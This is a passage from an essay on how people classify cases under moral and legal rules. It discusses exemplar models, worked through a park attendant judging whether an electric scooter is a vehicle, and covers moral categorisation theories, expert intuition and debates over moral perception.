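But this result comes from a task that encourages people to memorise individual cards, because there were only nine, they were shown repeatedly, and the two groups overlapped a lot. Even so, 13 of the 32 people never managed a run without errors. In a later test without feedback, people were still slightly more confident about 1010, but the difference was not statistically significant. An attendant who has seen thousands of cars has less reason to remember each one, and may well rely on a summary. She might use exemplars for rarer things, such as electric scooters.

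### The scooter in numbers

Medin and Schaffer multiplied similarities, so that one large difference can outweigh many resemblances. They give the example of a shop mannequin, which looks like a human being in most ways, though nobody classifies it as one. Robert Nosofsky extended their theory to features that vary by degree, such as speed or weight. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes the resulting theory, in which people represent a category such as birds by storing individual examples in memory.

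In Nosofsky's model, similarity falls as distance grows:

similarity = exp(−c·d)

Here d is the distance between the new thing and a remembered one, and c sets how steeply similarity falls. A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1. The probability of choosing a category is the new thing's summed similarity to that category's exemplars, divided by its summed similarity to all the exemplars:

P(vehicle) = S(vehicles) / [S(vehicles) + S(non-vehicles)]

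The distance between the two things is a weighted sum of their differences, and each weight represents how much attention a person gives to that kind of difference.

Suppose the attendant remembers two vehicles, a moped and a car, and two things that the by-law doesn't count as vehicles, a child's push scooter and a pram. An electric scooter arrives, and she compares it with all four on speed and bulk. The table uses invented numbers. In it, she first gives three-quarters of her attention to speed and a quarter to bulk, and then the reverse.

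| Remembered thing | Difference in speed | Difference in bulk | Distance when she attends mostly to speed | Distance when she attends mostly to bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Car | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Push scooter | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pram | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1, attending mostly to speed gives:

- Vehicles: exp(−1) + exp(−2) = 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503
- Non-vehicles: exp(−1) + exp(−3) = 0.368 + 0.050 = 0.418
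- P(vehicle) = 0.503 / 0.921 ≈ 0.55

Attending mostly to bulk gives:

- Vehicles: exp(−2) + exp(−3) = 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185
- Non-vehicles: exp(−0.5) + exp(−1) = 0.607 + 0.368 = 0.974
- P(vehicle) = 0.185 / 1.160 ≈ 0.16

So she goes from being almost evenly divided to being fairly sure that the scooter is not a vehicle, because her attention has changed. The scooter, her memories and the rule are the same as before.

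The model can also account for typicality without a prototype. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that people judge how typical something is by its summed similarity to the exemplars they remember. A robin would be a typical bird because it resembles many of the birds a person has seen.

### Moral judgement as categorisation

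McHugh and his co-authors apply research on categories directly to morality. Their theory has three premises:

1. To make a moral judgement is to categorise something as morally right, morally wrong or not morally relevant.
2. People do this with the same general process that they use to categorise anything else.
3. They do it while pursuing some goal, so the result depends heavily on context.

McHugh and his co-authors base their theory on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as "things to pack into a suitcase". People don't usually think of a toothbrush as a member of that category, but a frequent traveller can put the category together in a moment. They think people get better at classifying things as wrong in the same way. A child learns that hitting is wrong, and each time she or somebody else treats it as wrong,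 the classification becomes a little more automatic. McHugh and his co-authors reject fixed prototypes and stored exemplars as too rigid to explain how much people's judgements vary.

They use the theory to explain several findings, including moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something is wrong but can't say why. The standard example is a story about consensual incest that harms nobody. On their account, people learn that incest is wrong from others who say so, look disgusted and change the subject, so they learn to classify it firmly but get very little practice in giving reasons. People have similar trouble outside morality, for example in explaining why they would or wouldn't call an imaginary creature a cat.

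The theory also offers an explanation for why people are more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the story in a foreign language. McHugh and his co-authors suggest that the foreign language removes some of the emotional associations that usually accompany the judgement. They predict that the effect should shrink in people who have lived with the language, but not in people who have only studied it to a high standard. This is a good test because, if the effect arose from the effort of reading making people more careful, study would presumably shrink it too.

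Some of their evidence counts against a rival theory rather than specifically for their own. Kurt Gray and his colleagues hold that an immoral act is one in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim. If so, people who condemn the incest story should see harm in it, and people who don't condemn it should see none. In three studies with 723 participants, 17% didn't fit this pattern even when the researchers counted people as seeing harm if they merely agreed with a harm-based reason supplied to them. When the researchers counted only people who mentioned harm themselves, 55% didn't fit. These results are a problem for defining wrongness as harm, but many other theories would allow for them.

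McHugh and his co-authors admit that the parallels between moral and ordinary categorisation are "more suggestive than conclusive". A more serious weakness is that their theory can explain almost any pattern of judgement by saying that people learned it. The theory doesn't directly predict that people will judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. McHugh and his co-authors reply that people could have learned this distinction from others who already made it. But nobody can find out everything a person has learned, so it is hard to see what would count against this reply. Mikhail, who thinks that children hear too little to learn such distinctions, would want to know which experiences taught children this one.

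The second premise has independent support from philosophy. In *Are there "Moral" Judgments?*, Sackris and Larsen (2023) argue that moral judgements are not a distinct type of judgement. They find no feature that all and only moral judgements share, either in their subject matter or in the brain processes behind them. People have moralised almost everything, including diet. This argument shows that "moral judgement" has no obvious definition, but moral judgements could still form a category by family resemblance, since people may not use a definition for "bird" either. Sackris and Larsen consider the related reply that "moral" is merely vague, like "bald", and answer that people disagree even about the central cases.

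### Churchland's moral prototypes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in the 1990s that moral knowledge consists largely of learned prototypes. He based the idea on artificial neural networks, computer programs made of many simple connected units. A network can learn to sort pictures of faces, for instance, without being given a rule, by adjusting the strength of its connections after each mistake. It develops an internal map on which similar inputs lie close together and the typical members of each category lie near the middle of a region. Churchland thought that children learn to recognise lies, unfair shares and acts of kindness in roughly this way, from thousands of examples and corrections. Marcello Guarini later trained small networks on moral cases.

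The prototype account would explain why people can recognise cruelty much better than they can define it. It also suggests how some moral disputes arise. Two people may know the same facts about an early foetus, but only one of them matches it to the prototype of a person. Each could then argue by pointing out resemblances the other has missed, as people often do. But the account has trouble explaining how one of them could be right, since a network trained by bigots would acquire prototypes just as clear as anyone else's. Churchland would say that people can correct their prototypes through further social experience, much as scientists revise their theories, but it is debatable whether experience shows that a prototype is morally mistaken or only inconvenient.

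### James's command test

In *A theory of moral categorization*, Ariel James (2023) objects to all accounts that rely on similarity. Wrong acts don't look alike the way apples do. Very general concepts also have few features, which leaves little to compare. And a person can know that torture is wrong without ever encountering an instance of it, so James thinks this knowledge can't rely on exemplars.

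James proposes that people test a case against a command. He imagines a driver who speeds up just after the signal at a crossing has changed, and runs over a pedestrian who has almost reached the pavement. The judgement has five stages:

1. Witnesses describe what the driver did.
2. The driver offers his own version, such as that he was under stress and not paying attention.
3. Someone asks whether a person should do such a thing, whatever the excuse.
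4. If the answer is no, the act violates a command.
5. The person then labels the act "wrong".

James is right that wrong acts needn't look alike, but they can be similar in other ways. In his own model, people represent a case by its agent, victim, intentions, causes and consequences, and they could use these features to compare it with other cases. The torture example doesn't seem decisive either, because most people have been hurt, have seen others hurt and have heard stories about cruelty, and torture is similar to all of these.

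James's model also leaves out most of the problem of classification. Before the command is applied, the witnesses have already described the driver as speeding up and running someone over. A command such as "do not harm people" applies only if someone takes the act to be a case of harming, a step that Kant said no further rule could supply. At most, the model explains how people come to call an act wrong once they have classified it.

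### "Wrong" and "a lie"

McHugh and James both try to explain how people classify an act as wrong. A practical syllogism instead requires classifying the case under a term in the rule. If the rule is "do not lie", the minor premise is "this is a lie". The attendant's minor premise, "this is a vehicle", isn't a moral judgement, and she may think the rider has broken the by-law without doing anything morally wrong.

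Perhaps people often judge an act wrong without first classifying it as something more specific, such as a lie. In principle, an exemplar model could do this by comparing the act's features directly with those of remembered wrong acts. People sometimes feel that something is wrong with an offer before they can say what it is. If people usually judged this way, they would seldom need a minor premise such as "this is a lie".

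But McHugh's account of learning seems to need the specific categories. A child who has learned that hitting is wrong strengthens that classification each time she meets the same behaviour, which requires her mind to treat the new act as hitting. McHugh and his co-authors also think she may later group hitting and kicking together as "causing harm to people", which is still a category of actions with "wrong" attached to it.

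Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, provide some evidence that people keep track of what kind of wrong an act is, as well as how bad it is. They chose acts that other people had rated almost equally wrong but that violated different values, such as fairness, liberty or loyalty. They then told 372 people about one thing a person had done and asked how likely that person was to do another. For example, if someone pushes into a queue, how likely is he to drive past an injured man?

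The average estimate was 63% when both acts were unfair, but 46% when one was unfair and the other interfered with somebody's liberty. This suggests that people remembered what kind of act the first one was, not only that it was fairly wrong. The pattern didn't hold for every kind. For two violations of purity, such as viewing deviant pornography, the average was 36%, slightly lower than for one violation of purity and one of authority. These kinds are also much broader than "lie" or "theft", and predicting what a person will do next is a different task from judging what he has done.

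The category "wrong" probably could not replace more specific ones such as theft and lying, because these call for different remedies and allow different defences. Someone who has stolen a bicycle should return it, and someone who has lied should usually tell the truth. A man accused of theft can reply that the owner lent him the bicycle, but that would not answer an accusation that he lied about where he had been. Anyone who knew only that he had done something wrong would not know what to ask him or what he should do about it. So even if people can sometimes judge an act wrong without first classifying it more specifically, they need the specific category to apply a particular rule.

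### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an older objection to explaining classification by similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar means very little unless we say in what respect. The scooter is like a moped in being fast, like a pram in being light, and like a tomato in being red. The calculation for the scooter gave definite answers only because it started with two respects, speed and bulk, and a weight for each. Choosing those respects from everything that is true of a scooter is a small version of the frame problem.

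Exemplar theorists accept that similarity isn't fixed. Nosofsky and Johansen hold that it depends on context and changes systematically as people attend to different features. They suggest that learning may explain which features people attend to. If the attendant's supervisor corrects her whenever she ignores speed, she will come to give speed more weight without needing to consult a rule about which features matter. In that respect the model fits Wright's blind cases rather well, and it may help explain how training could produce them.

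Purposes also direct attention. McHugh and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people read either that somebody used a basketball when a boat sank or that a basketball was well worn. People who had read about the boat were quicker to confirm that basketballs float. Everyone already knew this, but it was relevant only to the sentence about the boat. Similarly, an attendant who takes the by-law to be about collisions may attend to speed, and one who takes it to be about damage to the paths may attend to bulk. This would partly support Fuller's view, because the rule's purpose would affect how the attendant classified the scooter even though she never asked herself what the rule was for.

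Similarity still helps explain how people classify things, but much of the explanation depends on the weights given to different features. Researchers usually estimate these weights from the same answers the model is supposed to explain, as Medin and Schaffer did when they fitted their theory to their data. A model with adjustable weights can fit many patterns of answers, including some that people would never give. It explains more when researchers fix the weights in advance, for instance by training people to attend to one feature, and then predict how those people will classify something new.

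## Do people see what a situation calls for, or infer it?

In the scooter calculation, the attendant's verdict changed when her attention moved from speed to bulk. Some philosophers in Aristotle's tradition think moral character works in much the same way, and that a good person differs from others mainly in what she notices. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a rule and a minor premise behind each of her judgements. Their opponents think she infers what to do, but so quickly and habitually that it feels like seeing.

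### McDowell's kind person

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue is a form of knowledge. A kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, and this is her whole reason for acting, so she needs no extra incentive such as a good reputation. He calls her sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". In his view, she need not classify her behaviour as kind, or even have the concept of kindness. She may think of it only as the thing to do.

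Suppose she is about to leave for a party when a friend rings up in tears. She knows that the friend is in trouble, that the host is expecting her, and that she has had a dull week. McDowell would explain her decision to stay and talk in two stages:

1. Her conception of how to live leads her to see one of these facts as salient, namely that her friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort.
2. That fact serves as the minor premise. Together with her concern for her friends, it explains why she misses the party.

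McDowell keeps the minor premise, but he thinks the difficult part is seeing which of many true minor premises matters. Nobody can write down the major premise, because it would have to contain the agent's whole conception of how to live. However subtle her code of rules, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.

McDowell thinks this should be fairly obvious to anyone without a theory to defend. He argues mainly against one reason for resisting it, the worry that a person with no formula behind her judgements can't really be consistent and must be making it up as she goes along. He relies on Wittgenstein's point that people agree on how to follow even "add 2" only because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If that is enough for consistency in arithmetic, McDowell sees no reason to require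 more for judgements about kindness. He also thinks that a hidden formula would make moral learning harder to explain. A child sees a few examples, hears some talk about why they were right, and then copes with new cases. It would be even more remarkable if she had used those few examples to work out a universal principle that no adult can state.

This is a good defence of the idea that somebody can judge rationally without a code, but weaker support for the claim that morality has no code. The awkward cases count mainly against absolute principles, since "the fact that something is a lie counts against saying it" is compatible with any number of cases in which lying is right. McDowell could reply that such principles don't determine which consideration should win, and that nobody can rank the considerations in advance. But he goes further and says that for a virtuous person the salient reason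 silences the others, where most people would say that it outweighs them. On this view, a brave man who sees that he must go back for a wounded friend doesn't regard the danger as any reason to stay away. Many people would think him just as brave if he did regard it as a reason and went back anyway.

McDowell holds that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation is enough to explain what she does, but it is also hard to see what evidence could count against this view. In Darley and Latané's experiment with the apparent seizure, most students seem to have realised that the emergency was real, and many still failed to help. McDowell follows Aristotle in saying that a competing desire clouds such people's appreciation of what they see. But if failing to act always shows that a person's view was clouded, no experiment could show that someone saw clearly and did nothing.

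However, McDowell uses the practical syllogism to set out a person's reasons, which she need not have thought through beforehand, and isn't really offering a psychological hypothesis. He also allows that a physiological mechanism may underlie what she does. Her brain could run something like Nosofsky's model, with thousands of remembered cases and shifting weights, without giving her any principle she could reason from.

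### From novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, did make a psychological claim. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that people who learn a skill typically pass through five stages, which they illustrated with driving and chess:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a set speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses features that she has learned to recognise from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
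3. A competent driver chooses a goal, which tells her which of the many features to attend to.
4. A proficient driver sees immediately what matters, for instance that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what to do as well, and normally just does it.

The brothers later applied this to ethics. A child might start with the rule "never lie", but an ethical expert eventually tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any rule. They thought people who look for the rules behind an expert's behaviour are likely to find only the ones she used as a beginner and no longer uses.

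As one piece of evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play very fast games, at about five seconds a move, while adding up numbers he heard roughly once a second. He held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that good fast chess doesn't depend on conscious calculation, but they tested only one player, and adding numbers would not stop him from unconsciously recognising kinds of position.

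Other research suggests that chess masters do recognise familiar groupings of pieces. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chessboard for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master was much better than a beginner with positions from real games, but had little or no advantage when the pieces stood at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters store a large number of these groupings in memory, and Simon came to think that an expert's intuition is simply recognition. The Dreyfus brothers also held that experts recognise situations, but as wholes similar to earlier ones, without breaking them down into features. Both views imply that experts classify situations, and they disagree about how, much as theories of classification disagree about whether people use definitions or exemplars.

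Hubert Dreyfus later criticised McDowell for holding that concepts shape what a skilled person does even when she is absorbed in doing it. McDowell replied that they can do so without her stepping back to think. Both agreed that she doesn't deliberate, so asking experts whether they deliberated could not settle the dispute.

### Twenty-six fire commanders

The psychologists Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco (1986) studied experts whose decisions were far more urgent. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports their interviews with 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires they had fought. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have done something else. They had expected the commanders to compare a couple of options each time, but found evidence of this at fewer than 12% of these points. At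 about 80%, the commander recognised the kind of situation and took the action it suggested.

Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander who recognises a familiar kind of fire also knows what to aim for, which signs to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the usual response. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan or thinks of another. He therefore considers options one at a time, without ranking them.

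In one of Klein's best-known stories, a lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it, but it didn't die down as it should have. The living room was also hotter than he expected, and oddly quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon after, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein's explanation is that the lieutenant had classified the fire as a kitchen fire, and what he saw and heard didn't fit.

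If Klein is right, people who recognise what to do without comparing options are still classifying the situation. The lieutenant's definite expectations about heat and noise make sense only if he took the fire to be of a particular kind. In Klein's model, once a commander has classified the situation, he rarely has to choose between options.

The figures have weaknesses. The commanders described the fires some time afterwards, and may have forgotten alternatives they considered only briefly. The researchers also had to decide what counted as a decision point or a comparison. A commander's report that he compared nothing is weak evidence about what his brain did without his knowledge. But the main finding, that experienced people under pressure seldom weigh several options, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

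The kinds an expert recognises may not be the kinds that rules mention. After ten years at the gate, the attendant may sort arrivals into people to wave through, people to have a word with and people to stop. She might group an electric scooter differently depending on whether its rider is a nervous pensioner or a teenager doing stunts. She would be classifying people and their behaviour without asking whether the scooter is a vehicle. If she then had to cite the by-law, she would need to classify the scooter again, in the by-law's terms. So an expert could recognise what kind of situation she faces, and respond to it, without forming the minor premise of any rule.

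There is also some doubt whether ethical expertise could develop in the same way. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, agreed that people acquire trustworthy intuitions only when their surroundings are regular enough to learn and they get plenty of feedback. A fire commander finds out within minutes whether the water worked, but someone who tells a kind lie may never learn whether it was right.

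### Harman's burning cat

A person could go and look at a basement fire, but it is harder to say what there is to see when an act is wrong. The usual example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who in 1977 imagined someone coming round a corner to find young hoodlums pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight. Harman wrote that the person doesn't need to work out that this is wrong, because "you can see that it is wrong".

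Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, asks whether people literally see that an act is wrong. He begins with what both sides can accept about an onlooker who sees hoodlums set fire to a cat. She has learned to recognise such acts as wrong, and her moral beliefs affect how she reacts. Her horror, her view of the flames and her sense that the act is wrong seem to her like a single experience. If she does infer that the act is wrong, she may be unaware of it.

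They disagree about which part of this experience represents the act as wrong. Defenders of moral perception, in the strong sense that Väyrynen discusses, hold that her perceptual experience represents the act as wrong, much as it represents the flames as orange. In his view, the sight of the cat prompts a thought or feeling, and that represents the act as wrong. He compares this with being frightened by strange noises in a dark forest. The fear is part of the person's overall experience, which would be different without it, but she doesn't hear the fear.

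Preston Werner defends the strong view by adapting a method that Susanna Siegel uses for other properties. After someone learns to recognise pine trees, her experience of a wood seems to change, though the shapes and colours are the same. Siegel thinks the best explanation may be that the experience now represents some of the trees as pines. In Werner's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes it, two people watch a father hug his child. One has ordinary emotions and is moved, while the other has a condition that prevents emotional empathy and is not moved. Werner argues that their experiences differ because only the first person perceives the goodness of the hug.

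A more obvious explanation is that only one of them feels any emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection and adds that the other man may lack the necessary moral concepts, or may perceive the goodness but fail to respond to it. Psychologists also disagree about what is wrong with people who have such conditions, so these cases are poor evidence of what everyone else perceives.

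Väyrynen avoids some of these difficulties by giving his unemotional onlooker, Alex, the same moral concepts and the same view of the cat as Norma, whose emotions are normal. Alex can tell from the cat's behaviour that it is in distress, and he knows that causing such distress is bad, but he has to infer that this act is bad. The act strikes Norma as bad immediately. Her reaction reliably accompanies bad acts, she would not easily have had it if the act had not been bad, and she forms moral beliefs from it without effort. Someone might take this as evidence that her experience represents badness.

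But the same is true of Marie, a physicist in another of Väyrynen's examples. When she looks at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, she says she can see a proton going by. She reliably reacts this way to protons, without having to think about it. It doesn't follow that her visual experience represents a proton, because she may have learned to move very quickly from the trail to a judgement about its cause.

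Väyrynen suggests that Norma likewise moves from what she sees and already believes to the view that the act is bad, through "an implicit habitual inference" or some other transition in thought. He thinks this explanation is simpler than one that adds badness to the content of perception, because everyone already accepts that people make such transitions and have such emotions.

It also covers more cases. People react in much the same way to a photograph of a child living on the street, an imagined hit-and-run, and a description of a man falling from a footbridge. In the last two cases they aren't perceiving the event. Väyrynen thinks it more likely that people use one ability in all these cases than that they have a special perceptual ability for events they witness.

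Defenders of moral perception can compare moral impressions to visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after one has measured them. Some people likewise can't help experiencing an act as wrong after deciding that there is nothing wrong with it. Väyrynen replies that emotional habits are slow to change too, so his account predicts the same persistence. He also argues that checking a moral impression is more like checking a piece of reasoning than like measuring the lines, because people who doubt such an impression tend to look for considerations they have missed or imagine the situation from another person's point of view.

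This seems right, although people do sometimes check a moral impression by looking again. Faraci, in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, imagines a convincing fake of a burning cat, made with a mechanical cat and holographic flames. An onlooker who suspected a trick would go closer, but she would be checking whether a real cat was burning. The fake would produce the sense of wrongness just as well as a real burning, and Faraci uses the example to show that this sense depends on perceiving ordinary facts.

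Väyrynen's own explanation is rather loose. He allows that the transition might be an inference from a moral principle, or something more like recognising a pattern that the person can't put into words. These processes are very different, because a principle would supply the major premise of a practical syllogism, while someone who recognised a pattern might be judging by her memory of similar cases. Väyrynen gives us reason to think that the moral judgement comes after perception, but he doesn't explain how people make it.

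### Audi's weaker claim

In *Moral Perception* (2013), Robert Audi defends a more modest view. He suggests that someone could see a terrible injustice by watching soldiers shoot citizens who were peacefully criticising their government. In his view, we perceive the injustice by perceiving the facts that make the act unjust. As Väyrynen notes, this doesn't commit Audi to saying that the injustice appears in the content of perceptual experience. Audi and Väyrynen could therefore agree on nearly everything that goes on in the onlooker's mind.

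She can't see all the facts that make the shooting unjust. She sees uniforms, guns and people falling. She may know from the news that the dead were citizens, that they were protesting peacefully and that the government had ordered the soldiers to fire. Väyrynen thinks Audi underestimates how complicated such facts are. If she has to supply half of them from memory, it is less natural to say that she perceived the injustice.

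Wrong acts also don't look alike, as James noted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin McBrayer answers this kind of objection by pointing out that people can see that a rattlesnake and a loaded gun are both dangerous, though the two look different. This helps only if people perceive that the gun is dangerous. Väyrynen could say that here too they see a metal object and quickly judge it dangerous because they know what guns do.

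### What vision delivers in a thirtieth of a second

All these philosophers assume that people can see who is doing what to whom. Alon Hafri, Anna Papafragou and John Trueswell (2013) tested how long people need to look to do this, in an experiment described in *Thematic roles*, a review of research on how people represent the participants in an event. Adults saw pictures of one person acting on another, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 or 73 milliseconds. Even at 37 milliseconds, they did better than chance on questions such as whether the boy was performing the action.

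The review cautions that people could pass this test by recognising a pusher and somebody being pushed, without using any general idea of an agent, who acts, and a patient, who is acted on. Hafri and his colleagues also found that people relied partly on posture, such as the outstretched arms typical of someone acting on another person. And interpreting a picture may take several times longer than the picture is on the screen.

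Results also vary with the pictures. When Christian Dobel and his colleagues used line drawings of complex scenes in 2007, people identified the action in only 19% of trials at 100 milliseconds and 46% at 300. Chen and Trueswell, in *Searching for Events*, say that how fast this happens is not fully settled.

People may keep track of these roles even when they have no reason to. In *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes is Rapid, Automatic, and Interacts*, participants looked at a series of pictures of a man and a woman interacting, and judged a person's gender as quickly as they could. The task didn't depend on who was acting on whom, but participants were slower when the person they were looking for had been the agent in one picture and was the patient in the next, or the other way round. This happened even when the actors, the action and the person's position had also changed, so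 the effect wasn't just due to seeing a similar picture twice.

These experiments provide evidence about the early steps of classification. Mikhail's act trees start from information about who did what, and vision may provide some of it without effort or intention. If so, a person who recognises a shove doesn't have to infer it from shapes and colours. But the experiments don't suggest that people can tell in 37 milliseconds whether the shove is an assault or a rescue.

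The roles themselves might still influence the moral judgement that follows. If vision gave priority to agents, for example, an onlooker might think of the person pushing before the person being hurt. Knowlton, Schwitzgebel and Hafri (2026), in *To act or be acted upon*, say it is unclear whether vision and language give the two roles similar priority.

### Moral words and pyjamas

In *The Moral Pop-out Effect* (2014), Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel flashed strings of letters on a screen so briefly that people could only just read them, and asked whether each string was a word. People were more often right about words connected with morality, such as "kill" and "should", than about comparable words such as "die" and "could". Gantman and Van Bavel concluded that people are more likely to become visually aware of things that matter morally.

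Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2015) gave a more ordinary explanation in *Enhanced Visual Awareness for Morality and Pajamas?* The moral words were related to one another, and the other words mostly weren't. Reading one word makes related words easier to recognise for a while, as "doctor" does for "nurse", so people might have done better with the moral words just because they had been reading other moral words. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothes, such as "pyjamas", in place of the moral ones. They found the same sort of advantage for these words, and also for words about transport.

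Gantman and Van Bavel disputed this explanation. But the pyjama finding is a serious problem for them, because nobody thinks human vision is especially sensitive to nightwear. If any group of related words produces the effect, it reflects how memory is organised. Even if moral words did have an advantage of their own, reading the word "kill" is very different from recognising a killing, because the word looks nothing like the act and a person has to learn what it means.

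Firestone and Scholl argued more generally that there is little good evidence that beliefs and desires change what people see. This matters for Werner's view because he and others suggest that moral properties get into perception through cognitive penetration, in which a person's beliefs, emotions or other mental states alter her perceptual experience itself. Väyrynen grants for the sake of argument that cognitive penetration can happen, but he didn't need to if Firestone and Scholl are right.

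### The slap in the car park

Suppose psychologists one day settled what happens in the onlooker's mind. Philosophers would still want to know whether she is entitled to her belief. Sarah McGrath gives an everyday example, in which a frustrated adult outside a supermarket hits a child across the face and the child draws back in pain. McGrath assumes that anyone watching knows that this was wrong. She argues that they know it by perception, because the alternative explanation, inference, doesn't work. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, sets out the version of inference that she attacks:

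- This adult did such-and-such.
- Anyone who does such-and-such acts wrongly.
- So this adult acted wrongly.

This inference is effectively a practical syllogism. McGrath objects that the onlooker doesn't seem to reason at all, and that she would have to know some non-moral description that is always enough to make an act wrong. It is hard to say what that description would be. "Hitting a child" isn't enough if there could be an emergency in which somebody had to do it. Even if such a description exists, the onlooker would have to base her belief on it, and it seems unlikely that she does.

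Wodak answers that these objections prove too much. Like Mikhail, he compares morality with grammar. English speakers know at once that "this sentence are ungrammatical" contains a mistake, even if they can't state the rule, and people might apply moral rules in the same way. He admits that the comparison has limits, because intuition might also explain knowledge of grammar.

His other reply is that people seldom reason from rules without exceptions. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird reasonably conclude that Tweety can fly, even though penguins can't. "Birds fly" is a default, which holds unless something special prevents it. Wodak suggests that "hitting children is wrong" is also a default. McGrath worries that people could only learn such a generalisation by counting observed cases of wrongdoing, which would mean they had already perceived wrongness. Wodak thinks the generalisation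 is about the nature of hitting children, so people might establish it by argument, without counting cases.

Defaults also weaken the case for giving up on rules altogether. McDowell showed at most that no set of universal principles captures what a virtuous person knows, and a default allows exceptions. But somebody still has to notice when a default fails. If the adult hit the child to knock a wasp off his cheek, the onlooker should withdraw her conclusion, and she can't have a list of everything that would count as an excuse. McDowell would say that she needs the ability to see what is salient.

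Wodak also thinks that McGrath overlooked intuition, a rival to both perception and inference. According to intuitionists, some things seem true when we think about them, and we may believe them on that basis unless we have reason to doubt them. An advantage of this view is that it can explain real and imagined cases in the same way. A reader who imagines the slap in the car park can know that the adult acts wrongly, though there is no slap, and so no wrongness, for her to perceive. McGrath can answer that she claimed only that some moral knowledge is perceptual. But she then needs another explanation for the imagined cases, and that explanation may also work for the real ones.

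### Sam, Diane and the piano

Faraci doubts that calling moral knowledge perceptual would make it easier to explain. A person can learn that a certain smell means rain because she can smell the air, see the rain and notice that they go together. To learn in this way that burning cats is wrong, she would need some independent experience of the wrongness. But if people experience wrongness only by way of other facts, she must already have connected it with something else, such as causing pain, and we can ask how she learned that connection. Faraci originally concluded that perceptual moral knowledge must rest on some moral knowledge that isn't perceptual.

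Werner replied that this treats perception as too much like an argument. He can easily tell a piano from a guitar by ear, but he has no idea which features of the sound distinguish them. His auditory system gets from those features to the instrument by a subpersonal process, and he doesn't need to know any principle connecting them.

Faraci accepts this, but thinks the problem remains. He imagines Sam, who believes that burning cats is wrong and consciously applies this belief to the case he sees. Diane has no such belief, but something in her perceptual system makes burning cats look wrong to her. Suppose that both respond this way only because of the culture they grew up in, and that this is a bad reason to trust Sam's belief. It would be odd to say that Diane knows the act is wrong and Sam doesn't, just because her brain classified the act unconsciously. If we need an explanation of why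 Sam's belief is reliable, we need one for Diane's perceptual system too.

The example of Sam and Diane helps to separate two questions that writers on moral perception often confuse. One, about mechanism, is what happens in a person between light reaching her eyes and her judging that something is wrong. The Dreyfus brothers disagree with Simon about this, Werner with Väyrynen, and Gantman and Van Bavel with their critics. Experiments could in principle settle these disputes, though Väyrynen and Werner have mostly argued from introspection and simplicity. The other question, about justification, is what entitles her to the judgement. McGrath and Wodak disagree about that, as do Werner and Faraci once they have agreed to talk about subpersonal processes.

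Whether we form a belief by inference doesn't settle whether its justification depends on premises. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought that perception works by unconscious inference. Wodak points out that, even if this is true, it doesn't follow that our perceptual beliefs are only as well justified as the premises of those inferences. We may not even know what the premises are. A belief could also need support from a general principle even if it came to mind without any reasoning.

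McDowell is mainly concerned with justification, although he writes about perception throughout. He wants to show that a kind person can be right, and have good reasons, without a rule that would prove it to an outsider. His view is compatible with her brain making many unconscious inferences, but it would be harder to defend if someone wrote down a short list of principles that agreed with every considered judgement she ever made.

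## Does the verdict shape the classification?

The onlooker in the supermarket car park supposedly sees a slap, classifies it as hitting a child, and concludes that it is wrong. In most of the theories so far, a person describes the case, classifies it and then applies the rule, and the verdict has no effect on the earlier steps. Fuller's account of the sleeping passenger is the main exception.

Suppose the same electric scooter arrives at the park gate twice, ridden first by a boy who has been chasing the ducks and then by a midwife on her way to a birth. The attendant may well want to treat the riders differently. But if the one-way picture is right and she classifies the scooter before thinking about the verdict, she should be equally sure both times that it is, or isn't, a vehicle.

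### The chairman and the environment

Many moral and legal rules depend on whether somebody acted intentionally. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has long argued that people don't treat this as simply a question about what was in the person's mind. His *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* (2010) describes a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. They start the programme, and the environment is harmed.

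Most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But when the researchers change only the word "harm" to "help" in the story, most say he helped it unintentionally. In both versions he knew what would happen, didn't care, and wanted the profits.

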